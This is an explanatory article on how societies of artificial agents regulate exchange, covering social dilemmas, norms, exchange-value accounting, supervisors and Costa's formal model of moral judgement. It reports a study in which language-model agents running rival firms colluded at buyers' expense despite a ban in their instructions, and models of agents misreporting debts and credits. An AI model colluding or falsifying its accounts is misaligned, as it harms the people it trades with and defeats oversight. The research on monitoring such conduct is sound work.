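# Interactional moral systems: how societies of artificial agents regulate exchange

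## Exchange among artificial agents and why it needs regulating

An artificial agent is a computer program that uses information about its situation to choose actions in pursuit of a goal. Agents that work for different owners often depend on one another, because one has data that another lacks, or spare computing time when another has a backlog. Exchange is any interaction in which agents do things for one another, whether at the same time or weeks apart. An interactional moral system is a set of social mechanisms that regulate such exchange. Among people, these mechanisms include debts, blame and loss of reputation, and researchers have built versions of them for machines.

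The phrase "interactional moral systems" comes from Antônio Carlos da Rocha Costa and Helder Coelho, who in 2019 published a model of the moral regulation of exchange among artificial agents. A designer can write rules for the agents, but the agents may not follow them. Costa and Coelho ask how far agents can keep exchange in order through their own interactions, based on what they come to owe one another and how they judge one another's conduct.

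Exchange takes place in an agent society, which Costa's *Moral Systems of Agent Societies* defines by four properties. The society is open, so agents may enter and leave freely. It is organised, meaning that individual and group activities fit together in some arrangement. It is persistent, because this arrangement lasts whichever agents are present. It is situated in a definite environment, with objects that the agents can use. Openness causes most of the problems for exchange, because agents can leave without settling their debts.

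### A service that costs 1 and is worth 3

Suppose two members of such a society, A and B, can each do the other a service, such as cleaning a data set. Each service lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 3. Each agent must decide whether to give or withhold the service without knowing what the other will do, and they will not meet again.

If both agents give, each receives 3 and loses 1, for a net gain of 2. If A gives and B withholds, A loses 1 and B gains 3. If both withhold, neither gains or loses anything.

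| | B gives | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
| **A withholds** | A gets 3, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B gives, A gets 2 by giving and 3 by withholding. If B withholds, A gets −1 by giving and 0 by withholding. Withholding is better by 1 in either case, because A saves the cost of giving, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do. The same is true for B. Both therefore withhold and get 0, though each would have got 2 if both had given.

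An outcome is a Nash equilibrium when no player could do better by changing only its own choice. Mutual withholding is the only equilibrium of a single round, as *Evolutionary Dynamics with Self-Interaction Learning in Networked Systems* (2025) points out for the general form of the game. Mutual giving is better for both agents but is not an equilibrium, because either agent could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by withholding.

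A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate. The example above is the donation game, a special case of the prisoner's dilemma. A donor bears a cost *c* to provide a larger benefit *b*, so the four payoffs are *b* − *c*, −*c*, *b* and 0. Raising the benefit does not remove the dilemma. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) tests agents built on language models with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5. Each refusal then wastes 4 instead of the earlier 2, but the donor still saves 1 by refusing.

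Withholders do better than givers even when most of the society gives. In *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) calculate the average payoffs in a population of *N* agents, any of whom may meet any other. Givers receive *c* + *b*/(*N* − 1) less than withholders. The second term arises because a giver cannot meet itself, so it has one fewer giver among its possible partners than a withholder has. With 100 agents and the payoffs of A and B, the gap is about 1.03, whether five agents give or ninety-five. Nguyen and colleagues model change in a population by assuming that agents tend to copy whoever is doing better, and under that assumption giving tends to die out.

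### The same problem in a group

Many exchanges run through a common pool, such as a shared data store that every agent can read and any agent can add to. The standard model is the public goods game. Each of *n* agents either contributes an amount *c* or contributes nothing. The contributions are multiplied by a factor *r*, and all *n* agents share the result equally, whoever paid in. If *k* of the other agents contribute, the payoffs are:

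- for an agent that contributes: *rc*(*k* + 1)/*n* − *c*
- for an agent that withholds: *rck*/*n*

The first line minus the second is *rc*/*n* − *c*. An agent gets back a fraction *r*/*n* of what it contributes, so contributing leaves it worse off whenever *r* is smaller than *n*. If everyone contributes, each agent gets *rc* − *c*, which is a gain whenever *r* is larger than 1. The dilemma therefore exists when *r* is between 1 and *n*.

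With four agents, a contribution of 1 and a factor of 2, each agent nets 1 if all contribute. If one withholds, it nets 1.5 and the other three net 0.5 each. Groups are also harder to police than pairs. If B lets A down, A can refuse B the next service and nobody else suffers. In a group, an agent that stops contributing in protest at one free-rider also lowers the payoffs of the agents that contributed.

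All of this assumes a single round. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) restates the classic result that, in repeated play, the immediate gain from withholding can be smaller than the loss of future cooperation. Repetition is therefore one way out of the dilemma, but only for agents that expect to meet again and can tell what happened last time.

### Norms, conventions, laws and built-in constraints

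The payoff table contains no rule that A or B could break. Agent societies add rules, but "rule" can mean several things that work differently.

A convention is a shared way of acting that each agent follows because the others do, with no temptation to break it. Mellema, Jensen and Dignum (2020), in *Social rules for agent systems*, take their definition from the philosopher David Lewis. A pattern of behaviour is a convention if it is common knowledge that everyone conforms to it, that everyone expects the others to conform, and that everyone prefers to conform on condition that the others do. Their example is walking on the right-hand side of the pavement, which needs no enforcement because anyone who walks on the left bumps into people. The file format in which A and B send each other data is also a convention, but giving in the one-round donation game cannot be, because A does better by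 withholding even when B gives, which violates Lewis's last condition.

A norm is a shared rule about what agents must, may or must not do, and breaking it draws disapproval or a penalty. "Whoever has received a service must return one" would be a norm for A and B. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) summarises an influential account by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in which a person follows a social norm because of two expectations. The first is that enough other people follow it. The second is that those people think one ought to follow it, and may penalise anyone who does not. On Bicchieri's account, conventions lack the second expectation, and moral rules need neither because people follow them from inner conviction.

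Norms can be arbitrary, such as which side of the pavement to walk on. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on such norms by placing them as newcomers in a simulated café or shop with a hidden rule, which might put a marked zone off limits or require the queue to zigzag. An agent can finish its errand without obeying, but if it breaks the rule, it loses points and gets a red cross visible to everyone. Such a rule is a norm because of how the community responds to it, whether or not the rule is useful.

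Laws are norms that an institution has written down. Mellema and colleagues note that a law is hard to change, that everyone is expected to know it, and that it states the consequences of breaking it. A law also applies to an agent no matter how many others ignore it, whereas a convention no longer exists once nobody follows it.

A built-in constraint leaves an agent no choice, as when a school that forbids parents to park at its entrance puts up a barrier. Mellema and colleagues still count this as a norm, which they call "regimented". In *Regulated MAS* (multi-agent systems), Noriega, Chopra and colleagues resist that usage because, they argue, a constraint no agent can violate looks more like the conservation of energy than like a norm. The disagreement is partly about words, but their usage seems better suited to a study of moral regulation, since it makes little sense to praise an agent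 for not doing what it could not have done.

### Preventing a breach or answering it

Designers who want two agents to exchange services fairly can use regimentation, which makes a breach impossible, or regulation, which leaves a breach possible but gives the agents reason not to commit one. Noriega and colleagues trace this distinction to earlier work by Jones and Sergot.

Regimentation is very effective where it is possible. If a trading platform holds both services and releases them together or not at all, two cells of the payoff table disappear. The choice is then between 2 and 0, which removes the dilemma. But the platform has to control both services, and both have to be ready at once. If A delivers on Monday and B is not due to deliver until Friday, or if the platform cannot tell a clean data set from a badly cleaned one, the two outcomes become possible again. Noriega and colleagues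 give the example of a bank, whose software can make an overdraft impossible but cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) describes a similar limit for software that runs buildings. Designers can block a command that would violate a norm about a physical state, but they cannot ensure that the state itself complies with the norm. For example, a heating system can reject a command to overheat a room, but the room may still overheat in hot weather.

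Regulation usually works through sanctions, which are rewards or penalties given in response to an agent's conduct. A penalty of 1.5 on withholding lowers A's payoffs for withholding from 3 and 0 to 1.5 and −1.5, so giving, at 2 and −1, is now better whatever B does. Any penalty above 1 has this effect if it is certain. If only half of all breaches are detected, the penalty has to exceed 2 to keep the expected penalty above 1. This calculation leaves out who monitors the agents and who bears the burden of imposing penalties, and much of the research on cooperation is about those two problems.

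Noriega and colleagues consider regulation worthwhile when agents make their own decisions by means the system cannot control, may be malicious or incompetent, come and go, and represent parties whose interests conflict. The activity must also recur and be visible to others. An open society of agents trading for different owners meets most of these conditions, though others cannot always see the trades.

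Stating a rule is not enough to regulate artificial agents. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), pairs of language-model agents ran competing firms in a simulated market, where they could profit by dividing the products between them at the buyers' expense. Banning collusion in the agents' instructions did not reliably reduce it. In another condition, a separate program monitored the market and applied penalties from a published schedule, without overriding the firms' decisions. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs with no governance and 5.6% of runs with this program, with 90 runs in each condition.

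### Three kinds of agent

Evidence about these mechanisms comes from agents built in very different ways. Some follow fixed rules that a programmer wrote, such as "give to anyone who gave to you last time". Others learn by trying actions, and a training procedure makes the actions that earned more reward more likely in future. Language-model agents use a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text) to produce each decision from a written description of the situation. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) contrasts older systems, where designers wrote norms as formal rules and monitoring programs could fine or exclude offenders, with language-model agents, whose norms are mostly instructions in ordinary language.

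Li and colleagues used all three in one test. Programmed agents made up the community, and the newcomer was either a language-model agent or one trained by reward. A trial counted as a success if the newcomer finished the errand without breaching a norm. Claude Opus 5, the strongest of seven language models, succeeded in 55.3% of trials in familiar surroundings. After a million steps of practice on each norm, two versions of the reward-trained agent succeeded in 8.0% and 12.7% of trials, and in 2.0% when the floor plan was new. A programmed agent with the norm built in scored 100%, which shows only that the test can be passed. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 44.0% to 90.7% once it was told the norm, so most of its difficulty lay in finding out what the rule was.

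Programmed agents are useful because a researcher can trace an outcome to its cause. In the rule-based part of *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), every agent in a run has the same preferences for producing and attacking, so a difference between runs must come from the rule. Such a simulation can show that a mechanism works if agents behave in a certain way, but not that any other agents do behave that way. According to the same study, the settings of its programmed agents have no direct counterpart in its language-model agents. Researchers therefore have to check case by case whether the two kinds of agent give the same result. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), programmed altruists sharing a scarce resource outlasted selfish agents. Larger language models gave the same result, but in smaller ones, starting out altruistic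 or selfish had a different effect.

Results with reward-trained agents show how agents behave under a given set of payoffs after enough practice. A language model already has habits from its training and may never respond to the payoffs in that way. Its habits also differ from those of people, even where its aggregate behaviour looks similar. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, reran a large human experiment on the prisoner's dilemma with nine language models. The best-matching model reproduced the early fall in cooperation and its later levelling off. But on a regular grid of players, people varied far more than the model's agents in how often they cooperated, with a standard deviation of 0.170 against 0.069. This difference matters when designing sanctions, since a penalty that suffices for a uniform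 population may fail against a stubborn minority.

"Language-model agent" is a loose category. Liu and colleagues compared seven families of models at successive stages of training, in games that included a three-player donation game. When the total benefit to the others was 2.4 times the giver's cost and the models could see forty past rounds, those with only their initial training on text gave in 54.3% of decisions on average. With the same payoffs, the figure was 15.9% after training on example answers and 11.7% after further training on preferences or rewards. The category also overlaps with reward-trained agents: *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a language model trained by reward on social dilemmas until it cooperated with cooperators and withheld from an opponent that always withheld. A finding about how a language model treats its partners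 therefore needs to include the model's name and training history, and it may not hold after further training.

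## Keeping account of favours: credit, debt and balance

If A cleans a data set for B on Monday and B has nothing useful to offer until Friday, the two agents need some account of what B owes. The psychologist Jean Piaget's theory of exchange between people offers one way to keep it. Each party to a service rates it for itself, and these ratings, called exchange values, give rise to credits and debts. According to *Cooperative Interactions* (Rodrigues and Luck, 2007), *A System of Exchange Values to Support Social Interactions in Artificial Societies* (Rodrigues, Rocha Costa and Bordini, 2003) was the first to propose using exchange values for artificial agents.

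Two years later, *Systems of exchange values as tools for multi-agent organizations* (Dimuro, Rocha Costa and Palazzo, 2005) used the theory to model a whole organisation. In the model, an action counts as a service only if everyone involved understands it as intended for the other agent, so B owes A nothing for data that A left open by mistake. The ratings can be as rough as "good" or "worse than last time" and don't have to be amounts of money.

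### Four values in two stages

An exchange has two stages. In stage I, A performs a service for B. In stage II, A calls in the debt and B performs a service for A. Each stage has four values:

| | Stage I: A serves B | Stage II: B repays A |
|---|---|---|
| **Investment (*r*)** | what the service costs A | what the return service costs B |
| **Satisfaction (*s*)** | how far A's service satisfies B | how far B's service satisfies A |
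| **Debt (*t*)** | what B accepts that it owes A | what B accepts when A asks for payment |
| **Credit (*v*)** | what A gains the right to claim | what A claims |

Investment and satisfaction are material values because they rate a service already performed, while debt and credit are virtual values because they refer to a service still to come. Two agents that swap services on the spot need only material values, since each sees what it is getting and can adjust what it gives. If the return service is delayed, the agent that served first can rely only on the other's acknowledgement of the debt.

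Dimuro and colleagues take three equilibrium rules from Piaget. With a subscript for the stage, they are:

- Stage I is in equilibrium if *r*₁ = *s*₁ = *t*₁ = *v*₁. B's satisfaction matches A's investment, B acknowledges a debt equal to its satisfaction, and A gets a credit equal to that debt.
- Stage II is in equilibrium if *v*₂ = *t*₂ = *r*₂ = *s*₂. B accepts the debt that A claims, puts in that much work, and satisfies A to the same degree.
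- The two stages fit together if *v*₁ = *v*₂, so that A claims exactly the credit it earned.

By the first rule, A's credit equals its investment. By the third, A carries the same credit into stage II, and by the second, A's final satisfaction equals that credit. It follows that *r*₁ = *s*₂: what A invested equals what A finally receives. (The rules compare sizes. When Dimuro and colleagues add up an agent's balance, they count its investments as negative.)

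### A debt of 3 for a service worth 4

Suppose A invests 4 in cleaning the data and B is satisfied at 4, but B acknowledges a debt of only 3, so A's credit is 3. On Friday A claims 3, B accepts the claim and puts in 3 units of work, and A is satisfied at 3. A has invested 4 and received 3, so it is down by 1 and B is up by 1.

Only one of the seven equalities in the three rules has failed, namely *s*₁ = *t*₁. Everything on Friday followed the rules. If A checks only whether B repays the debt it has acknowledged, A will find nothing wrong, and after ten such exchanges A will be down by 10.

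Rodrigues and Luck list several reasons why B might acknowledge less than its satisfaction. B may have authority over A and feel no obligation, it may want to exploit A, or it may be too busy to commit its future time. A can stop dealing with B, or accept the loss because it will need something that only B provides.

A could also claim 4 on Friday instead of 3. If B gives way and delivers 4, A breaks even. Two equalities have failed, because B understated its debt and A claimed more than its recorded credit, but the errors cancel. Following the rules is therefore sufficient but not necessary for A to get back what it put in.

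### Why debts fade and what rules do about it

A debt can also shrink over time. Suppose B acknowledges the full 4, but A doesn't call in the debt for a year. By then the favour may have little to do with B's current situation, and B may count the debt as only 2. If B delivers 2, A loses 2 even though neither agent misjudged the original service. Dimuro and colleagues describe this fading as the main weakness of virtual values.

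On this theory, conserving virtual values is one of the essential purposes of social rules. Under a rule such as "return a favour when asked, however old it is", B must repay the debt whatever B now feels about it. Dimuro and colleagues note that such rules may be moral rules a group has developed over its history, or may come from a private contract between the two parties. Moral rules also correct other conduct that unbalances exchanges, such as B's habit of acknowledging 3 for a service worth 4. In *A Basis for an Exchange Value-Based Operational Notion of Morality*, da Rocha Costa and Dimuro (2007) later sketched a definition of morality for artificial agents in terms of these credits and debts.

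Debts may not fade among software agents as they do among people. An agent can store a record of a debt indefinitely, so B need not forget it. B may still lose its reason to return the favour, for example because it no longer needs A. The formal model by Dimuro and colleagues adds up credits and debts without reducing the old ones, so their simulations don't test whether rules can stop debts from fading.

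### Fair exchanges that end and unfair ones that last

In Piaget's theory, an exchange can be in equilibrium without being stable, and vice versa. Equilibrium means that the exchange values are fairly distributed between the agents, and stability means that the exchange continues over time.

An exchange can be in equilibrium without being stable, as when A and B each do the other a service worth 4, settle up, and never deal again because B leaves the society. Rodrigues and Luck describe a stable exchange out of equilibrium, in which a newcomer to a scientific community provides a good service to an established member, which rates it below its worth. If nobody else offers what the established member offers, the newcomer may go on serving that member at a loss. The two properties still affect each other, since an agent that keeps losing has a reason to leave if it can. But a designer can't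 conclude that exchanges are fair just because they continue.

The sociologist George Homans, who developed a theory of exchange after Piaget, was mainly interested in why people continue to exchange. He borrowed from the psychologist B. F. Skinner the idea that people repeat behaviour that has rewarded them. In an exchange, the reward is profit, defined as benefit minus cost, and a larger profit gives a stronger stimulus to continue. If A's services cost it 1 and bring back 2, while B's cost it 1 and bring back 6, A's profit is 1 and B's is 5. By Homans's measure, both have a reason to continue, despite the uneven division. Homans knew that the pursuit of profit may not give the partners the best joint result, and he added ideas that don't fit Skinner's psychology, such as a person's integrity before a group.

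Piaget's theory gives a designer rules for judging whether an exchange is balanced, but it doesn't explain how agents decide what to do next. Homans's theory has a decision rule, but the rule subtracts costs from benefits, so it can't use ratings like "good" and "better". Dimuro and colleagues propose combining the two, using Piaget's values for the accounts and a version of Homans's profit for the decisions. In their 2005 model, however, the agents don't make those decisions themselves.

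### A supervisor that recommends exchanges

In the model, an equilibrium supervisor monitors the balances between every pair of agents and recommends exchanges to correct them. The agents may ignore its recommendations, so Dimuro and colleagues compare it to a source of laws without a police force. They do not think the supervisor could implement moral rules, because they use that term for rules an agent follows from within.

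Agents can respond to an imbalance with punishment or reciprocation. Punishment imposes a loss on the agent that caused the imbalance, to discourage a repeat. Reciprocation makes that agent perform a service in return, and it is the basic form of correction in Piaget's theory because it can restore both agents' balances. In the earlier example, fining B 1 would bring B's balance down to 0 but leave A at −1, whereas a service from B to A that lowers B's balance by 1 and gives A a satisfaction of 1 would bring both to 0.

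The supervisor has to calculate with Piaget's ratings, which are only rough, so Dimuro and colleagues represent each rating as an interval, or range of numbers. Suppose a "regular" investment is the range from −8 to −4 and a "very good" satisfaction is the range from 4 to 8. An agent that has made the investment and received the satisfaction has a balance from −4 to 4. The midpoint is 0, so the supervisor treats the balance as settled, although the true figure could be as low as −4 or as high as 4. In practice, the supervisor accepts any midpoint within a set tolerance of 0.

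To choose its recommendations, the supervisor solves a Markov decision process. This is a model of decisions made in sequence, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken, and each action earns a reward. Its solution is a policy that specifies the best action in every state. The parts are as follows:

- The state records whether each agent's material balance with each partner is unfavourable, balanced or favourable, and by how much.
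- An action moves the balances of a pair. It can compensate an agent exactly, or move its balance some steps up or down.
- The rewards favour reaching balance in as few steps as possible.

If A's account is in deficit and B's is in surplus, the supervisor recommends a service from B to A that settles both at once. It then uses the virtual values to decide the kind of service. If A holds a credit against B, A should call it in (stage II). Otherwise, B has to offer the service unprompted (stage I).

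Reaching balance is harder when both agents are in deficit, as happens when each has put more into its work than the other got out of it. No single service can raise both balances, because providing a service always lowers the provider's own. Dimuro and colleagues prove that two fully obedient agents can still reach balance in at most four steps if the supervisor classifies balances finely enough for the tolerance it uses.

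They then simulated two agents over about 1,000 time steps. Values at each stage could range from −100 to 100, and a balance counted as settled if it lay between −25 and 25. Without a supervisor, exchanges were random. With one, the agents followed its recommendations for a fixed share of the time. The table gives the bound on the exchange balances in each run:

| Share of time the agents obeyed | Bound on balances |
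|---|---|
| No supervisor | ±2,400 |
| 1% | ±1,400 |
| 25% | ±700 |
| 50% | ±350 |
| 75% | ±185 |
| 100% | ±105 |

More obedience kept the balances closer to 0. Even with full obedience, the bound on the balances was slightly more than the largest value of a single service, probably because one large service can upset a balance that the next service has to restore.

The 1% result is less convincing than it looks, because there was only one simulation at each level of obedience. In the unsupervised run, one agent profited at the other's expense most of the time. With 1% obedience the agents took turns at being ahead, and Dimuro and colleagues conclude that even this little supervision stops one agent from profiting at the other's expense. But a running total of random amounts often stays on one side of 0 for a long time by chance. The agents obeyed only about ten times in 1,000 steps, and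 were out of balance almost throughout. It would take many runs to tell whether obeying those ten times made the difference.

The supervisor also had perfect information about every balance, which a central component would rarely have in an open society whose members work for different owners.

### Regulation without a supervisor

Rodrigues and Luck let the agents keep their own accounts. Their setting is bioinformatics, where research groups share data and computing services free of charge but can't serve everyone. They simulated 30 agents with four kinds of service. The agents differed in skill and expectations. They sent 800 requests in each run, and each agent could provide at most two services at once.

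In one condition, agents considered only credits and debts. They avoided partners that had failed to settle their debts, and gave priority to those with which they had the largest credits or debts. In the other, agents also considered whether past exchanges had been worthwhile. A requester moved a provider to the end of its list if the provider's service had been unsatisfactory, and a provider refused any requester that had rated its service below the effort the service had taken.

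Averaged over 50 runs, 26.4% of an agent's exchanges failed in the first condition and 6.9% in the second. Some of this drop was to be expected, since the agents were avoiding partners by the same measure that defined failure. It is more informative that choosiness reduced trade only slightly, from 769 exchanges to 756. The method did less well when good partners were scarce. With 40% of providers low-skilled, close to half of all exchanges failed in the first condition and just under 30% in the second.

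These agents choose their partners but don't change how they deal with them. In Macedo's *Uma abordagem evolucionária e espacial para o jogo da autorregulação* ("an evolutionary and spatial approach to the game of self-regulation", 2013), agents in a network also revise their strategies in search of better results, without knowing one another's strategies. *An evolutionary spatial game-based approach for the self-regulation of social exchanges* (Macedo, Dimuro and colleagues, 2014) reports that agents in this game come to make fairer exchanges and that more of their exchanges succeed.

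*Autorregulação de Processos de Trocas Sociais em SMA* ("self-regulation of social exchange processes in multi-agent systems"; von Laer, Dimuro and colleagues, 2014) presents a later version of the game for agents with explicit beliefs and goals. All values lie between 0 and 1. Each agent has a usual investment, a maximum it will invest and a minimum satisfaction it will accept, and a stage fails if it breaches either limit. Agents can also distort their accounts. An agent that plays down its debts acknowledges a debt of *t* = (1 − *k*)*s*, where *s* is its satisfaction and *k* is the degree of distortion. With *k* = 0.25, a satisfaction of 0.8 becomes a debt of 0.6, the same proportion as the 4 and 3 in the earlier example. An agent that inflates its credits claims *v* = *r* + (1 − *r*)*k*, where *r* is its investment. With the same *k*, an investment of 0.8 becomes a credit of 0.85.

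After dealing with all the others, an agent works out its fitness, which is its material payoff minus a penalty for envy if others did better and a penalty for guilt if others did worse. It then raises, lowers or keeps its investment and each of its two limits, which gives 27 possible adjustments. If fitness has risen since the last round, the agent becomes more likely to repeat the adjustment it made.

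Von Laer and colleagues ran 20 simulations of 300 rounds with five agents: a strong and a weak altruist, a strong and a weak egoist, and one they call rational. The average number of exchanges completed in both stages rose from 2.8 at the start to 13.6 at the end, while the number failing in both fell from 8.65 to 0.1. The final number of completed exchanges had a standard deviation of about 5 across runs. The simulations also included shared reputations and a central mediator that barred any agent with a reputation for selfishness from the next round, so they do not test self-regulation by the agents alone.

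The payoffs are a bigger problem. An agent that invests *r* and is later satisfied at *s* gets (1 − *r* + *s*)/2. If it serves its partner and gets nothing back, it gets (1 − *r*)/2, and if no exchange takes place, it gets 0. With *r* and *s* both at 0.5, these payoffs are 0.5, 0.25 and 0. An agent that gives and gets nothing back therefore does better than one that doesn't take part, whereas in the donation game it does worse. This removes much of the difficulty of starting an exchange, so the rise in completed exchanges is little evidence of whether agents would overcome it.

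### Ratings without a common scale

The equilibrium rules set A's investment equal to B's satisfaction, which makes sense only if both agents rate on the same scale. Rodrigues and Luck state this condition, which is hard to meet when agents are built by different owners. The values are also ordinal, so an agent can rank them but can't tell whether one gap is bigger than another. Strictly, A in the worked example knows that it received less than it invested, but not that its loss equals B's gain.

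Putting numbers on the ratings hides this difficulty. Gonçalves and Dimuro, in *Mecanismo para Regulação de Interações entre Agentes Baseados em Personalidades* ("a mechanism for regulating interactions between personality-based agents"), use a scale on which a high investment runs from 8 to 11 and a low one from 1 to 4, ignoring the minus signs. They call these numbers arbitrary and meant for test simulations. Suppose A has performed one high-investment service and B three low-investment ones. By the midpoints of these ranges, A has invested 9.5 and B 7.5. If "high" ran from 5 to 7 instead, it would still rank above "low", but A would have invested 6, less than B, even though the agents' ratings hadn't changed.

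Aiming for zero balances also causes trouble. When two agents serve each other in the donation game, both end up 2 ahead. This outcome is fair and is the reason to exchange at all, but the supervisor doesn't count it as equilibrium because satisfaction doesn't equal investment. Gonçalves and Dimuro's recommendations for two agents that are both ahead include a service that leaves its provider worse off and its receiver dissatisfied. Following that advice would destroy the gains from trade. A supervisor that aimed for equal balances instead of zero would avoid this, and Dimuro and colleagues do allow for other target states.

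These accounts also depend on agents reporting honestly. Gonçalves and Dimuro include agents that report high credits and low debts, and others that do the reverse. Their selfish agents overstate their satisfaction with what they receive, because this raises their own balance. But the supervisor asks the agent that is ahead to serve the one that is behind, so an agent that wanted to avoid work would understate its satisfaction. Rodrigues and Luck avoid the issue by having every requester report its true satisfaction, which the provider then records as its credit. They suggest that in real applications a provider could base its investment on measured quantities such as processing time or memory use, which an outsider could in principle check. Satisfaction is harder to check, because it depends on what the receiver wanted the service for, and the receiver has a reason to understate it.

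## Praise and blame: how agents judge one another's conduct

A moral judgement assigns praise or blame to an agent's conduct by applying a norm. If A does a service that gives B a satisfaction of 4, and B acknowledges a debt of only 3, an accurate account will show that A is down by 1. It won't show whether B did anything wrong, because B may have made an honest mistake. To blame B, an agent has to know what B did and have a norm that B's conduct breached.

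Da Rocha Costa and Dimuro suggested in 2007 that a notion of morality could make systems of agents more stable, though they called their formal definitions tentative. In *On Agent Interactions Governed by Morality*, Coelho, da Rocha Costa and Trigo distinguish the internal side of morality, which includes accepted norms and feelings such as shame, from its external side, behaviour. Agents usually have to judge one another by behaviour alone.

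Costa and Coelho published their 2019 model, *Interactional Moral Systems*, in *IEEE Transactions on Computational Social Systems*. This account is based on companion papers in which Costa developed the ideas of exchange, moral judgement and respect.

### A timed record of actions

Costa's starting point is the exchange process. As da Rocha Costa (2017) defines it in *Exchange process-based social mechanisms and social functions*, it is a sequence that lists, for each moment, the actions that two actors direct at each other:

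*ep* : *T* → ℘(*Act*) × ℘(*Act*)

Here *T* is the series of moments 0, 1, 2 and so on, *Act* is the set of all possible actions, and ℘(*Act*) is the set of all its subsets. Each moment therefore has a pair of sets, one for each actor, and either set may be empty (∅). Suppose A cleans a data set for B on Monday, asks for a service in return on Friday, and gets a refusal. The exchange process is:

| Moment | A's actions towards B | B's actions towards A |
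|---|---|---|
| Monday (0) | {clean the data set} | ∅ |
| Tuesday to Thursday (1–3) | ∅ | ∅ |
| Friday (4) | {ask for a service} | {refuse} |

This definition leaves out the exchange values of Costa's earlier models, so the record shows that B refused but not what A lost as a result. It also doesn't distinguish failing to answer a request from never receiving one. If B hadn't answered on Friday, its entry would have been ∅, as it was on Tuesday, when nobody had asked it for anything. To blame B for not answering, an agent needs a rule from outside the record about when B should have acted.

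A social mechanism is a structure built from such processes. Da Rocha Costa adapts the philosopher Mario Bunge's general definition of a system, so that a mechanism has five parts:

- its components, which are roles or organised groups of roles
- its environment, meaning everything in the society outside it
- the relations among its components, such as trust or power
- the exchange processes in which at least one component takes part
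- its interface, meaning the components that deal directly with outsiders

A mechanism defined this way is abstract, so to implement it, a designer also specifies which agent fills each role. If A is the data cleaner and leaves the society, another agent can take over the role and the mechanism continues.

Costa illustrates the idea with a fable about two agents, each of which needs one filled sweet a day. One can make only fillings and the other only hollow shells. Every day each puts two of its own products into a magic box and gets a filled sweet back. Neither knows the other exists. After many years one dies, the box stops working, and the survivor never finds out why.

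The box regulates exchange very well without moral judgement. But if the first agent had merely stopped contributing, the survivor would have seen the same thing and had nobody to blame. Costa concedes that functional accounts of this kind concentrate on a system's normal operation and cannot easily deal with deviations. Breaching a norm is a deviation, so a theory of moral regulation needs more than mechanisms.

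It also needs some standard for judging the mechanisms. Costa calls part of a society functional if it supports some other activity, whether the effects are good or bad. The longer case study in the 2017 paper models an analysis of schools by the sociologists Bourdieu and Passeron. In that analysis, schooling helps to reproduce a society's existing hierarchy, and a school can do this well while treating its pupils unfairly.

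### Norms, facts, judgements and the rules that license them

In *Moral Systems of Agent Societies*, Costa builds moral knowledge from four kinds of proposition:

- A moral norm prohibits, obliges or permits a class of agents to perform a class of conduct. An example is *oblig*(members, return a service when asked).
- A moral fact states that an agent performed, is performing or will perform some conduct at a given time. An example is that B refused on Friday.
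- A moral judgement states that an agent assigns praise or blame to a moral fact at a given time.
- A moral judgement rule states when an agent may make such a judgement.

Judgement rules take two forms, one for praise and one for blame. The rule for blame is:

If ¬*cmpl*(*cnd*, *n*) and *prfrm*ᵗ(*agⱼ*, *cnd*), then allowed [*asgn*ᵗ′(*agᵢ*, *prfrm*ᵗ(*agⱼ*, *cnd*), *blm*)]

If agent *j* performs conduct *cnd* at time *t*, and that conduct does not comply with norm *n*, then agent *i* may blame *j* for it at time *t*′. The rule for praise is the same except that the conduct does comply.

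The rule permits blame without requiring it, so A may overlook B's refusal. It also sets no limit on *t*′, so A could blame B ten years later. Because a moral fact may concern the future, A could blame B on Thursday for a refusal it expects on Friday. A designer might want to rule out some of these judgements, for example by requiring that *t*′ come after *t*.

### One refusal, judged twice

Each agent keeps its moral knowledge in a moral model, which Costa defines as a structure of five sets. The table shows A's model before and after it blames B:

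| Part of A's moral model | Before the refusal | What A adds |
|---|---|---|
| Agents and groups | A, B | nothing |
| Norms | members must return a service when asked | nothing |
| Judgement rules | the rules for praise and blame | nothing |
| Facts | A cleaned a data set for B on Monday | B refused on Friday; A blamed B on Saturday |
| Judgements | none | A blamed B on Saturday |

The judgement takes place in these steps:

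1. On Friday A asks for a service and B refuses. A records the refusal as a moral fact.
2. A compares the refusal with its norm and decides that it does not comply.
3. A's rules now allow it to blame B. On Saturday it does so, and adds the judgement to its model.
4. A third agent, C, learns what A has done. C's own model contains the norm that members must not blame anyone before asking for their reasons. A never asked B for a reason, so on Sunday C blames A for blaming B.

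The last step is possible because Costa counts judging as a kind of conduct. Every judgement in a model is therefore also one of its facts, which is why A's blame appears in two rows of the table. This lets a society regulate its judges as well as its traders. It also allows an endless chain of judgements, since B could now judge C's judgement of A, and Costa's rules set no limit.

Costa requires A to hold the judgement rule at the time of the judgement, but not at the time of the conduct. A could therefore adopt a new rule on Saturday and use it to blame B for something B did on Friday, when B had no chance to take the rule into account. To prevent this, a designer would have to require that the rule was in force when B acted, and probably that B could have known about it.

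### What A cannot see

Suppose B refused because it was in the middle of an urgent job for its owner. A sees only the refusal, so it cannot tell whether B was busy or idle.

Costa describes this limit with a definition of knowledge from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses. An agent knows a proposition if it is true in the actual state of the society and in every state the agent can't distinguish from the actual one. A therefore knows "B refused", which is true in both of the worlds above, but not "B was idle", which is true in only one. The definition relies on an imagined external observer who can see every detail of the society and so distinguish all its states.

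Costa then changes the definition so that each agent decides for itself which propositions are true. A may treat "B was idle" as true while B treats it as false. This suits a society of agents built by different owners, but a moral model can then contain errors, so an agent may blame another for something that never happened.

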